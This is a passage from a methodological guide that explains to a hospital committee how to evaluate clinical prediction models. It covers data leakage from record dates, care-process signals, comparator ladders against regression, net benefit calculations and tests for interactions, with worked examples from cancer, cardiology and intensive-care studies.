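If researchers take 30 March as the date of her cancer and let the model use everything up to the day before, the model can "predict" the cancer from the pathologist's report. Anyone who saw the report among the inputs would spot that mistake. But a model that uses only orders and codes still has the biopsy order as an input, and patients with an order for a pancreatic biopsy have cancer far more often than other people. Correcting the date of the outcome to 16 March doesn't remove the order either.

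A model that runs on 11 March may use an order from 10 March, which is in the record by then, but the prediction is useless because the doctor who placed the order already suspects cancer. A prediction on 1 March could have helped. To support a claim that a model finds cancers early, a study has to show how well the model predicts with only the data available on that date.

Dates in hospital records can mislead even careful researchers. Hospitals often assign the codes for a stay at discharge but file them under the admission date. A model that appears to use only first-day data may therefore be using the final diagnosis. The committee should ask when each item became visible in the live system, because that may differ from its recorded date.

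Placido and colleagues' study shows how much the last few months before a diagnosis can matter. It used the records of 6.2 million Danes, 23,985 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The patients with cancer received 95,358 diagnosis codes in the three months before the cancer code, compared with 27,131 in the three months before that. Most of the increase presumably came from patients being tested because they had symptoms. The codes that contributed most to predictions within six months of the diagnosis included jaundice, weight loss, abdominal pain and tumours of the digestive organs, the last of which is close to the diagnosis itself. At longer intervals, type 2 diabetes contributed more.

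The researchers then retrained the model without the final months of codes. For cancer within three years, the AUC changed as follows:

| Codes removed before diagnosis | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.879 |
| Last 3 months | 0.843 |
| Last 6 months | 0.829 |
| Last 12 months | 0.827 |

The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 for three months. The AUC hardly changes after six months, which suggests that the model learns something from the older history.

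But the AUC understates how large the loss would be in a clinic. Pancreatic cancer is rare and follow-up scans are expensive, so Placido and colleagues imagined a programme that follows only the 1,000 patients at highest risk out of a million aged 50 or over. If the model used all the codes, about 320 of the 1,000 patients it selected would develop the cancer within a year. If it left out codes from the last three months, the figure would be about 70. The researchers treat 70 as a cautious estimate of the number of patients with cancer whom doctors would not already be watching. A hospital should use that figure when budgeting for such a programme.

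The model also lost accuracy in a different health system. When Placido and colleagues ran the Danish model on VA records, translating the codes but changing nothing else, the AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.710. A new model trained on VA data reached 0.775. A pattern such as "three codes in one month" means something different in each system. The typical Dane in the data had 22 codes over 23 years, while the typical veteran had 188 over 12 years. The Danish data contain no records from family doctors, whereas the VA's include primary care, and billing rules also differ.

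Differences other than record-keeping also contributed to the drop. Nearly 86% of the veterans were men, and the definition of a case had changed from a code alone to a code plus a registry entry. The retrained model did better because it could adapt to all these differences at once. A successor by Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, uses 19,426 cases from the VA and adds prescriptions, which improved its predictions. Prescriptions need the same check on dates, because a new painkiller may be treating pain from an undiagnosed tumour.

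### Signals from what clinicians did

A care-process signal is information in a record that reflects what clinicians did or suspected rather than directly reflecting the patient's biology. A biopsy order is an extreme case. Most of these signals are much less obvious, and a model can pick them up from records made years before the outcome, so excluding the last few months of data before the outcome won't remove them all.

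In *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied what predicted survival three years later for all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether someone had ordered the test was associated with survival, whatever the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the orders (the hour, the day of the week and the frequency) predicted survival more accurately than the results did. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples early in the morning, so a sample taken at ten in the evening suggests that someone was worried about the patient.

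Because of this comparison, a committee can't assume that a model using laboratory data bases its predictions on the test results rather than their timing. But the comparison takes one test at a time, so it doesn't show that a model using many results together would learn mostly from timing. The timing of a test can also be a more accurate predictor than its result and still be inaccurate.

Sick patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Those in one of the sickest classes had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. Many researchers drop patients with sparse records, and so exclude healthy people more often than sick ones.

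Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, measured how well testing patterns alone predict complications. Their model uses 39 routine blood tests to predict which of 162 complications a hospital will newly record in the next two years. They trained and tested it on 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at one hospital in Munich. The full model had an average AUC of 0.734. A model given only the number of measurements and the length of time they covered reached 0.649, nearly two thirds of the way from chance (0.5) to the full model.

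A patient with failing kidneys has both abnormal results and more of them, so we can't conclude that two thirds of the full model's accuracy comes from testing patterns. The researchers also mixed up the tests, so that a potassium value might appear in place of a haemoglobin value, but kept the amount of testing the same. The AUC fell to 0.57, and they conclude that the model depends on the actual values. That is a fair conclusion about this model, but it doesn't show how much the values add for a hospital that already knows how often it tests each patient. The best available estimate of that is the increase in AUC from 0.649 to 0.734.

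Images contain these signals too. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a network on hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. It detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, the researchers could also identify the scanner almost perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) and often tell whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). When they predicted fractures without any image, from hospital data such as the department, the scanner and the priority of the order, the AUC was 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

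To find out what the image model relied on, they built new test groups. For each X-ray with a fracture, they picked the most similar X-ray without one, so that neither the scanner nor the patient's age, for example, could give the answer away:

| Variables matched | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
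| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than chance. If the researchers had checked only for age and sex, as many studies do, they would have passed it.

The network was weak. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, retrained only the last step of an existing network, and had just 572 images with fractures to train it on. They also labelled the images with a program that searched the radiologists' notes and recorded no fracture if the notes did not mention one. An earlier hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which first zooms in on the hip joint, kept its AUC of 0.99 after matching, although it was matched on fewer variables. So the experiment shows that an image model can work this way, and that a committee can test whether a particular one does.

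### Asthma and pneumonia

Care can reverse the apparent effect of a disease. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk as outpatients. A program that produced readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that people with asthma went to the doctor sooner, and that hospitals considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. As a result, their death rate was lower than the general population's.

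Every date and outcome in this example could be correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of all pneumonia patients died, and that asthma patients had a 5% risk of death with intensive care but would have had a 20% risk at home. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients is perfectly calibrated on past records. But if a hospital sends them home because of that prediction, their risk becomes 20%. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate than the readable program, and Caruana thinks it had probably learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it.

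A better test set would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in it would have received the same intensive care. The committee has to ask what treatment the patients in the training data received, and whether the model's output will change that treatment.

### Predicting cancer or detecting it early

Critics could argue that Mirai does with images what the pancreatic cancer model did with jaundice. The RSNA study of rising scores is relevant here because it used Mirai, as *Mammography Study Shows Dynamic Changes of AI Risk Scores* (Hall, 2026) reports. Researchers ran Mirai on 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 women, 817 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within a year of their last mammogram in the study.

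RSNA reports that the women with cancer had a median five-year risk score of 2.1 at five to six years before the last mammogram and 6.6 at that mammogram. The median rose most steeply in the last two years. In women without cancer, it stayed between 1.8 and 2.2.

The score of 6.6 mostly reflects detection. Screening found 83% of the cancers, presumably on that same last mammogram in most cases, so radiologists could see signs of cancer too. The researchers also excluded women whose cancer was found more than a year after their last mammogram, who would have been the best test of longer-range prediction.

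The earliest median score, 2.1, is more surprising because it is within the range for women who stayed healthy, so five or six years before diagnosis the typical woman with cancer had an ordinary score. But medians can hide a difference among the highest scores, which are the ones a clinic would act on. Constance Lehman, who led the study and is also chief executive of Clairity, which develops this kind of software, says the increase was detectable as early as six years before diagnosis. She is describing a trend in a large group, seen by looking back from known diagnoses. A doctor with a single mammogram can't see a trend and doesn't know whether the woman will be diagnosed with cancer.

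Whether this matters depends on what the clinic does with the score. If it sends women with high scores for an MRI, a score that responds to a hidden tumour is helpful, as long as the radiologist hasn't already seen it. If it offers them a drug to prevent cancer, the same score picks out women for whom prevention is too late. "Five-year risk" covers both situations, so the committee should ask for separate results for the first year and for years two to five.

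### When a care-process signal is legitimate

Banning care-process signals altogether would be a mistake. Agniel and colleagues say that researchers can learn about patients' health from these signals if they model them explicitly. A nurse who checks a patient every half hour may have noticed something that no blood test shows. A warning model based on this idea uses nursing records and has since been tested in a trial. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need next week can use any signal that improves the forecast.

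The pneumonia model shows how much a model's intended use matters. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers a model with such patterns correct for an insurer that only wants to know how many patients will die under current care. The same model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

A signal is fairly safe if the hospital has it at the index date, the model's output won't change the care that produces it, and the people who receive the score don't already know what it reflects. If they do know, they may count the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor who knows that her patient has just fallen may count the fall once from the history and again from the score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines an image score with the patient's details as if they were independent evidence. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared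 with 0.86 for a model that used both together and could allow for the overlap.

A useful signal can stop working without warning. If a hospital starts doing the same blood tests on everyone each morning, the number of tests will no longer help much in identifying who is ill. A new scanner, a new billing rule or a transfer to another hospital can have the same effect. In the Munich study, the AUC for fungal infections fell from 0.75 to 0.56 when the researchers ran the model on an American hospital database. They attribute part of such losses to differences in what hospitals must code and get paid for, and say that they can't separate these from real differences between the patients. For kidney disease, where predictions depend heavily on measurements of kidney function, the AUC fell less, from 0.74 to 0.69.

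Using a model can also weaken the signals it relies on. If doctors order fewer tests for patients with low scores, the model will score these patients as even lower risk because they have fewer tests.

### Tests to run

Most of these problems call for three tests that the developer can run on existing data.

**A gap before the outcome.** The developer should leave a gap between the data the model uses and the outcome it predicts, and should try several lengths, all longer than the usual time from first suspicion to diagnosis. Placido and colleagues removed the last months of data but kept the patients, which shows what the model can do with older information. Lübberstedt and colleagues instead excluded events that fell within the gap, which they varied from 30 to 180 days. With a 90-day gap, their AUC for death stayed at about 0.70, while the AUC for type 2 diabetes fell to 0.589.

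For illnesses that recur, the second method removes the patients who are ill most often, which accounts for part of any drop. Of the kidney disease records that a 90-day gap removed, 42% had another kidney event later. With either method, the developer should apply the gap to both the training and test data and report how many true cases remain above the threshold. The fall from 320 to 70 is more informative than the fall from 0.879 to 0.843.

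**A timing-only model.** The developer trains a second model on the dates and numbers of visits, orders and codes, without any results or images. If the full model reads images, the second model should also use the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. If the second model does nearly as well as the full one, the full model may mostly be measuring what the hospital's own doctors already suspect. A low score is reassuring only if the developer has included the relevant data on how care was delivered, and Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public collections of medical images don't contain these data. A hospital may therefore have to run this test on its own records.

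To match on process variables, the developer pairs each patient who has the disease with one who doesn't but had the same scanner, department, order priority and amount of testing, then measures the AUC on these pairs. A model that detects fractures from the bones in the image should still detect them in the matched patients.

Matching needs more care when the model predicts a future disease. Age is a real cause of risk, so matching on age lowers the AUC of even a good model. The developer should therefore match on process variables first and add patient variables separately. Matched groups are also small, with only 411 images in the last one Badgeley and colleagues used, and matching can balance only recorded variables. None of these tests would have caught the asthma problem, because the intensive care came after the index date. To catch it, the committee needs a clinician who knows how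 the hospital treated these patients.

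## Comparing the model with the best rule and tracing the gain

A model whose outcomes and dates pass these checks may still predict no better than a rule that a physician could use instead. Developers usually compare a new model with the current guideline, but this comparison does not separate the possible reasons for an improvement. The model may use data that the guideline ignores. It may have been fitted to patients much like those in the test, whereas the guideline was based on other patients years earlier. It may also follow a curve where the guideline uses a cut-off, and it may use interactions between variables. A rule that a physician can read can include extra data, newer weights and curves. Only large numbers of interactions, or image patterns that have no name, require a program that nobody can summarise.

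### A ladder of comparators

To separate these sources, a developer can build several models between the guideline and the full model, each with one more freedom than the one before, and test them all on the same patients:

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Current guideline or score, as clinics use it | starting point |
| Logistic regression refitted on the full model's inputs | more inputs, and weights suited to these patients |
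| Flexible additive model | a curve for each input |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | interactions between two inputs |
| Full model | interactions among three or more inputs, and patterns in raw images |

If more complex models predict no better than the refitted regression, the hospital can use the regression and print its coefficients. Weng and colleagues' neural network, for example, hardly improved on their regression.

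The additive models have the form

log-odds of disease = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Functions like f₁ and f₂ are curves that a physician can look at, such as one showing how risk changes with age. Functions like f₁₂ are grids of values for pairs of inputs. The flexible additive model omits the grids. Since 20 inputs make 190 pairs, developers usually keep only the few grids that help most, which they must choose without using the test patients' data.

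A regression on raw pixels makes no sense, so for images the developer can give the regression the features radiologists already record, such as breast density. The difference between this regression and the full model shows what the model finds beyond those features. The developer can also enter the image model's score as a single input to an additive model, to test whether it is enough to add the score's contribution to that of the patient's record.

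The evaluation of a forerunner of Mirai shows how much a missing comparator can mislead. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes the study, in which Yala and colleagues tested four models on 3,978 patients. Tyrer-Cuzick had an AUC of 0.62, a logistic regression on standard clinical risk factors 0.67, a deep-learning model of the mammogram 0.68, and a hybrid of image and risk factors 0.70. A reader who saw only the Tyrer-Cuzick and hybrid results would credit deep learning with the whole gain of 0.08, although the regression alone achieved 0.05 of it.

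### Machine learning against logistic regression

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had built both a logistic regression and a machine-learning model. They found 282 comparisons with usable AUCs and checked each for five kinds of unfairness, which still make a good checklist for a committee:

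- The researchers tested a model on patients they had used to build it, or did not explain how they tested it.
- They let the data select the inputs for only one of the models.
- They treated continuous inputs differently, for example by cutting age into bands only for the regression.
- They gave the models different inputs.
- They corrected for a rare outcome in only one model.

In the 145 comparisons without any of these problems, the average difference in AUC between machine learning and regression was zero. In the other 137, machine learning's AUC was higher by an average of 0.34 on a log-odds scale, equivalent to an AUC of 0.81 where regression had 0.75. The most common problem was poor validation, which was unclear or potentially biased in 48 of the 71 studies, often because researchers had tuned settings or selected variables using data from all the patients.

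The finding of "no difference" has a margin of error. The 95% interval for the fair comparisons runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so where regression reaches 0.75, machine learning might typically reach anything from 0.71 to 0.78. The typical study was also small, with 1,250 patients and eight events per input, which gave flexible models little chance to find real interactions. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025) cites research suggesting that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, may need more than 20 times as many events per input as a regression.

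The regressions were mostly simple. Only seven studies clearly checked for nonlinear relationships, and 63 did not mention interactions. Simple sums still predicted about as well as machine-learning models that could have used both. But Christodoulou and colleagues excluded images and other data with very large numbers of inputs, so their result does not apply to Mirai.

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 have found much the same for tabular data. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) reports pooled AUCs of 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for machine learning, but none of its 28 studies had assessed calibration. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, by Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, covers 90 studies from a search up to January 2026. The best machine-learning models were not significantly better than the best regressions at predicting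 preterm birth or small babies, but they were better at predicting stillbirth (p = 0.03). One significant difference across three outcomes is weak evidence, and almost all the studies had a high risk of bias.

Some reviews favour machine learning. In *Predictive performance of machine learning models* (2026), which covers stroke, random forests had a pooled AUC of 0.85 and logistic regression 0.75. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* gives 0.846 and 0.775 for leaks after stomach surgery, but only two of its studies used machine learning and the difference was not significant. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* found that machine learning predicted better in every cancer except cervical, although many of its studies lacked a consistent comparison with conventional models. In *Systematic evaluation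 of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, which covers clot removal after stroke, regressions averaged 0.83 and machine learning 0.81. The regressions ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 and the machine-learning models from 0.65 to 0.98, so comparing only the best results would have favoured machine learning despite its lower average.

Such pooled averages can mislead. *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* (2026) argues that different models have no common "true AUC" for an average to estimate, because AUC depends on the patients in each study. Patients are easier to rank when some are very ill and others nearly well. If researchers happened to test random forests in such groups and regressions in more uniform ones, the forests would have the higher average even if they were no better. Comparing models on the same patients avoids this problem, and in the obesity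 review the difference measured this way was small and uncertain.

Hu's explanation fits most of these findings. Machine learning is clearly better for images and free text. Clinical tables tend to be noisy and moderate in size, with a few inputs that experts chose because higher values mean higher risk. Regression does well on such data. When a developer offers a program that uses twenty items from a health record, the committee should therefore expect a regression to perform nearly as well and ask to see the regression's results.

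### Mirai against breast density

Physicians can state a rule based on breast density, and such rules have legal force in the United States. Since September 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required clinics to tell women whether their breasts are dense, and more than 30 states tie insurance cover for extra scans to density. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide a tumour on a mammogram.

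AJMC's *Rethinking Supplemental Screening* (2026) describes a JAMA Network Open study comparing this rule with Mirai. The study used 123,091 mammograms from 67,019 women, taken between 2009 and 2018 at five sites of one health system, and excluded those used to develop Mirai. For predicting cancer within five years, Mirai had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for density. Adding density to Mirai did not improve the AUC (0.70), so Mirai probably already captures the risk information in density.

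The two methods often disagreed about individual women. Cancer developed in 6.0% of the women with non-dense breasts whose risk Mirai put above 3%, but in only 1.2% of the women with dense breasts whose risk it put below 1.7%. The law would direct extra scans to the second group. *Mammography Study Suggests Deep Learning Model Offers More Accurate Risk Stratification* (Hall, 2026) adds that Mirai outperformed density in White, Black, Asian and Hispanic women, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.72. Over 82% of the women were White, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines.

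But density is a weak comparator because the researchers reduced it to "dense" or "not dense", and a test with two answers can't rank patients finely. The AUC of such a test is the average of its sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy women it doesn't flag). If we also reduce Mirai to a yes or no at a 3% threshold, its sensitivity is 49.1%, its specificity about 78%, and its AUC about 0.64. So a good part of the gap between 0.71 and 0.53 comes from comparing a continuous score with a yes/no answer.

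A better rule than density alone was also available. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a Swedish cohort in which a regression on density, age and body mass index reached an AUC of 0.63 over three years. Adding family history and hormone therapy raised it to 0.64, and adding computer-detected masses and calcium deposits raised it to 0.71. These figures can't be compared directly with Mirai's because the patients and the period differ, but they do show that density predicts better when combined with other factors. The American study shows whether Mirai should replace density in the law, but not how far Mirai beats the best rule a physician could write down.

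### Net benefit

A hospital deciding whom to scan needs to know what each policy achieves at its chosen threshold. Net benefit puts this into one number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of people the policy flags who get the disease, FP is the number it flags who don't, n is everyone tested, and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 3%, t/(1 − t) is 3/97, so about 32 false alarms cancel out the benefit of correctly flagging one cancer. A hospital that is unwilling to accept that many false alarms for each cancer flagged should choose a higher threshold.

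In AJMC's figures, 41.4% of mammograms showed dense breasts. Cancer followed 3.2% of these and 2.6% of the others, so the overall rate was about 2.85%, or 28.5 per 1,000 mammograms. Mirai flagged 22.7% of all mammograms, and these included 49.1% of the cancers, while the mammograms flagged for density included 46.0%.

| Policy at a 3% threshold | Flagged per 1,000 | With cancer | Without cancer | Net benefit per 1,000 |
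|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer if Mirai is above 3% | 227 | 14.0 | 213 | 7.4 |
| Refer if breasts are dense | 414 | 13.1 | 401 | 0.7 |
| Refer everyone | 1,000 | 28.5 | 972 | −1.6 |
| Refer no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, weighting the 213 false alarms by 3/97 gives 6.6, and subtracting that from 14.0 leaves 7.4. Referring by density is barely better than referring no one. Mirai's lead of 6.7 is equivalent to finding 6.7 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms with no extra false alarms. Most of the lead actually comes from sparing about 190 women per 1,000 an extra scan.

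The order of the policies can change with the threshold. According to RSNA, the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, recommend that women consider MRI from a five-year risk of 1.7%. If we estimate the sizes of Mirai's lower risk groups from their cancer rates, the net benefit per 1,000 at this threshold is about 14 for Mirai, 12 for referring everyone and 6 for density. A hospital that accepts 58 false alarms for each cancer, as this threshold implies, would therefore do better to scan every woman than to follow the density rule. Mirai's advantage over scanning everyone is under 3 per 1,000.

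These sums count a cancer that appears in year four as a success, although there may be nothing for an MRI to find this year. Extra scans mainly help women whose mammogram has just missed a tumour. Mirai's high-risk group did have more missed cancers than its low-risk group (2.1 versus 0.6 per 1,000), but Mirai was not significantly better than density at predicting them. There were so few missed cancers that the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Even so, the 7.4 measures risk prediction, and a hospital can't use it to forecast what its MRI scans will find.

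### Sudden death in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden cardiac death, often in young people. An implanted defibrillator can prevent this, but many patients carry one for decades without ever needing it. MAARS, a model from Johns Hopkins University, predicts who is at risk from contrast MRI scans, health records and the reports of heart imaging. The researchers developed it with 553 patients and had another 284 from a second hospital. AuntMinnie gives these results from internal cross-validation:

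| Method | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guideline | 0.54 | 95% | 15% | 50% |
| HCM Risk-SCD calculator | 0.54 | 63% | 47% | 55% |
| American guideline | 0.62 | 89% | 31% | 54% |
| Imaging reports only | 0.80 | 84% | 62% | 72% |
| Health records only | 0.84 | 84% | 72% | 77% |
| Contrast MRI only | 0.86 | 89% | 75% | 81% |
| MAARS, all sources | 0.89 | 79% | 82% | 80% |

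These figures are second-hand, from a press account, but the pattern is clear. Going from the American guideline to MRI alone raises the AUC by 0.24, and combining all the sources raises it by another 0.03. Interactions between sources therefore can't explain most of the gain. The table has no regression or additive model on the same inputs, so we can't tell whether the single-source models needed interactions within their own inputs. They may just have had better data than the guidelines use.

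The "89% accuracy" that the same account attributes to MAARS is its AUC of 0.89. In the table, the model's accuracy (the share of patients it classifies correctly) is 80%, one point lower than for MRI alone. That figure also depends on how many patients had an event, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the numbers of patients with and without one. The American guideline's accuracy of 54% fits its other figures only if about 40% of patients had an event, and few clinics see a rate close to that.

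The choice between MAARS and the guideline also depends on how doctors weigh the two kinds of error. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patients would have a cardiac arrest. At the sensitivities and specificities in the table, the American guideline would flag about 36 of them and MAARS about 32. The guideline would also flag 662 patients who did not need a defibrillator, and MAARS 173. A cardiologist would prefer the guideline only if protecting one more patient justified roughly 120 more unneeded implants. Some might think it did when a 20-year-old could die, but most would probably choose MAARS if these figures held in their own clinic.

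A registry study suggests what the missing comparator could look like. AJMC's *CMR Imaging, NT-proBNP Improve Risk Prediction in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) describes 2,698 patients at 44 centres, followed for an average of nearly seven years. The main outcome was death from the disease, a dangerous arrhythmia, a heart transplant or an implanted pump, and it occurred in 104 patients. The study's model uses the extent of scarring on MRI, the left ventricle's mass and its volume after each beat, any history of heart failure, and NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A physician can write this model down. For example, each extra ten percentage points of scar multiplies the rate of events by 1.86, so twenty points multiply it by about 3.5.

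Its C-index, a version of AUC for data with different lengths of follow-up, was 0.77. This can't be compared with the 0.89 for MAARS, because the outcomes and patients differ. For sudden death and arrhythmias, the predictors in the registry study included the extent of scarring, the mass of the left ventricle, its ejection fraction (the share of its blood it pumps out with each beat) and NT-proBNP. Researchers should fit a formula with those four inputs to the MAARS patients and compare it with MAARS on the same outcome. If the formula performed nearly as well, cardiologists would have a rule they could read, and the main advance would be the measurement of scar.

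### Testing for interactions

When the full model beats a refitted regression, three tests help show whether interactions are responsible. In the most direct test, the developer fits the ladder's pairwise additive model with and without the grids for pairs and compares the two versions on new patients. If the grids improve the predictions, interactions matter in these data, and physicians can inspect the grids to see which ones. If the full model is better still, it may be using combinations of three or more inputs, or it may just have been better tuned, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

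Friedman's H statistic examines a model that already exists. To calculate it for two inputs j and k, the analyst first sets input j to one value for every patient, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for each value of j gives a curve, F_j. The analyst makes F_k in the same way, and F_jk by setting both inputs together. After shifting all three so that each averages zero over the patients,

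H² = sum of (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / sum of F_jk²

with both sums taken over the patients. If the model only adds the two inputs, the numerator is zero. An H² of 0.24 means that 24% of the variation in the joint effect comes from interaction. (Some programs report H, the square root, which looks larger.) The result depends on the scale, so the analyst should work in log-odds if the comparison is with logistic regression.

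H becomes unwieldy for an image with millions of pixels. Hessel and Lee, who study models that combine text and images, proposed a test that treats each source as a whole. They find the additive function closest to the trained model by running the model on every record paired with every image, including pairs from different patients. For a patient with record r and image v, the additive projection is

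projection(r, v) = average over all images with record r + average over all records with image v − average over all pairs

The analyst then compares the projection's accuracy with the model's. If the two are equal, the interactions the model learned between record and image do not improve its accuracy.

In the invented lung nodule example from the discussion of fusion, four patients represent the four combinations of growth and recent pneumonia, and the image shows only whether the nodule has grown.

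| Patient | Model | Additive projection |
|---|---|---|
| No growth, no pneumonia | 5% | 8% |
| No growth, recent pneumonia | 5% | 3% |
| Growth, no pneumonia | 40% | 29% |
| Growth, recent pneumonia | 8% | 13% |

For the patient with growth and no pneumonia, the model's log-odds are −0.41. The log-odds average −1.67 when her record is paired with each of the two kinds of image, −1.42 when her image is paired with each of the two kinds of record, and −2.18 over all four pairs. The projection is −1.67 − 1.42 + 2.18 = −0.91, which is a risk of 29%. For each of the four patients, the model's log-odds are 0.51 above or below the projection. H² for this model is 0.24.

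If the model's risks are right, the projection has the same AUC as the model. Both rank growth without pneumonia highest and growth after pneumonia next. The projection separates the two groups with stable nodules, but their real risks are equal, so on average this does not change the AUC. However, a clinic that biopsies patients at a predicted risk of 10% or more would biopsy those with growth after pneumonia if it used the projection, but not if it used the model. Analysts should therefore compare calibration and net benefit as well as AUC before they decide that an interaction does not matter.

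The result is different when the effect of one finding reverses depending on whether the other is present. Suppose that risk is 10% when exactly one of two findings is present and 2% otherwise, with equal numbers of patients in all four groups. The model's AUC is about 0.68. The averages in the projection are all the same, so the projection gives every patient the same risk and has an AUC of 0.5.

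H and the projection describe the model and not the disease. An overfitted model can have a large H and predict badly. Both methods also create patients who could not exist, such as an 80-year-old's record with a 40-year-old's mammogram, and a model's output for such a pair may mean little. Moreover, a model that relies on an interaction may not need it. An additive model trained from the start can find other ways to use the same data and may do better than the projection, so a developer should test both. (SHAP, a popular method for dividing one prediction among its inputs, serves a different purpose.)

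Researchers who combine images and records rarely do any of this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion is not one-size-fits-all*, predicted heart attacks and other cardiac events from chest CT and health records. CT alone had an AUC of 0.742, and records alone 0.732. Simply joining the lists of numbers that represent each source and passing them to a small neural network gave 0.790, and the best of their more elaborate designs gave 0.796. At another site, CT alone had an AUC of 0.725, the simple join 0.733 and the best design 0.740. The elaborate designs added very little, and the simple join's gain doesn't show whether interactions between image and record matter, because its neural network can combine the two in any way.

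*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and Wu, 2026) describes a model designed to make interactions between data sources visible. The model has ten separate routes. Three use one source each (measurements, notes or X-rays), six use one source adjusted by another, and one uses all three. The model gives each route a weight for each patient. A heavy weight on "notes adjusted by X-ray" doesn't prove an interaction, because the equations add the original notes back into that route and the notes alone can produce the weight. Switching routes off and measuring the loss of accuracy is more informative, though a model retrained without those routes might recover some of the lost accuracy.

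### Chest X-rays and physicians in intensive care

Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, asked whether X-rays improve predictions from records, and also compared the models with physicians. They wanted to predict which intensive care patients in San Diego would need a ventilator within 24 hours. An existing model, Vent.io, uses only the record. The new model turns the record and the latest chest X-ray into two lists of numbers and joins them with a gate:

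combined = (1 − g) × record + g × X-ray

The model calculates the gate g, a number between 0 and 1, from both lists. An X-ray can therefore count heavily for one patient and hardly at all for another, which is an interaction.

On patients treated between October 2024 and May 2025, Vent.io had an AUC of 0.752. The new model reached 0.860 with one pretrained image network and 0.858 with another. In a larger test on the hospital's own data, the AUC was 0.757 with the record alone, 0.711 with the X-ray alone, 0.776 when attention combined the two and 0.833 when the gate did. The method of combining them evidently mattered. But Lu and Nemati did not test a plain sum of the record and X-ray scores, so it is unknown how much interactions contributed.

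Despite its higher AUC, the new model caught fewer of the patients who needed a ventilator in the live test. The researchers had set each model's threshold on earlier patients to catch about 60% of those who would need one. In the live test, Vent.io caught 74%, and the two versions of the new model caught 39% and 30%. The published percentages fit 23 patients who needed ventilation and 166 who did not. On those numbers, Vent.io caught 17 patients with 105 false alarms, and the better-ranking version of the new model caught nine with 28. Vent.io caught eight more patients but raised 77 more false alarms. An intensive care unit that would accept ten false alarms to catch one more patient should prefer Vent.io at these settings, despite its lower AUC. A new threshold might well reverse that preference, but the hospital would have to choose one and test the model again.

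The physicians made 247 predictions. Although their median confidence was 8 out of 10, they identified only three of the 14 patients who needed a ventilator and wrongly expected nine others to need one. Lu and Nemati conclude that the models identified substantially more of the patients who needed one. With only 14 cases, however, the physicians' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%, a range that includes the detection rates of both versions of the new model. The physicians also raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 96%, compared with 83% and 91% for the two versions.

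The two groups apparently didn't contain the same patients either. The paper describes the predictions as matched in time, but no whole number out of 14 gives the new model's 39% or 30%. The groups may differ because the new model left out patients without a recent X-ray. Doctors order X-rays more readily for patients who worry them, so the remaining patients may differ from the rest in ways that affect both the model's and the physicians' predictions. A fair comparison needs both predictions for every patient, made at the same time, with the same number of false alarms allowed for each.

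## Testing whether the result repeats

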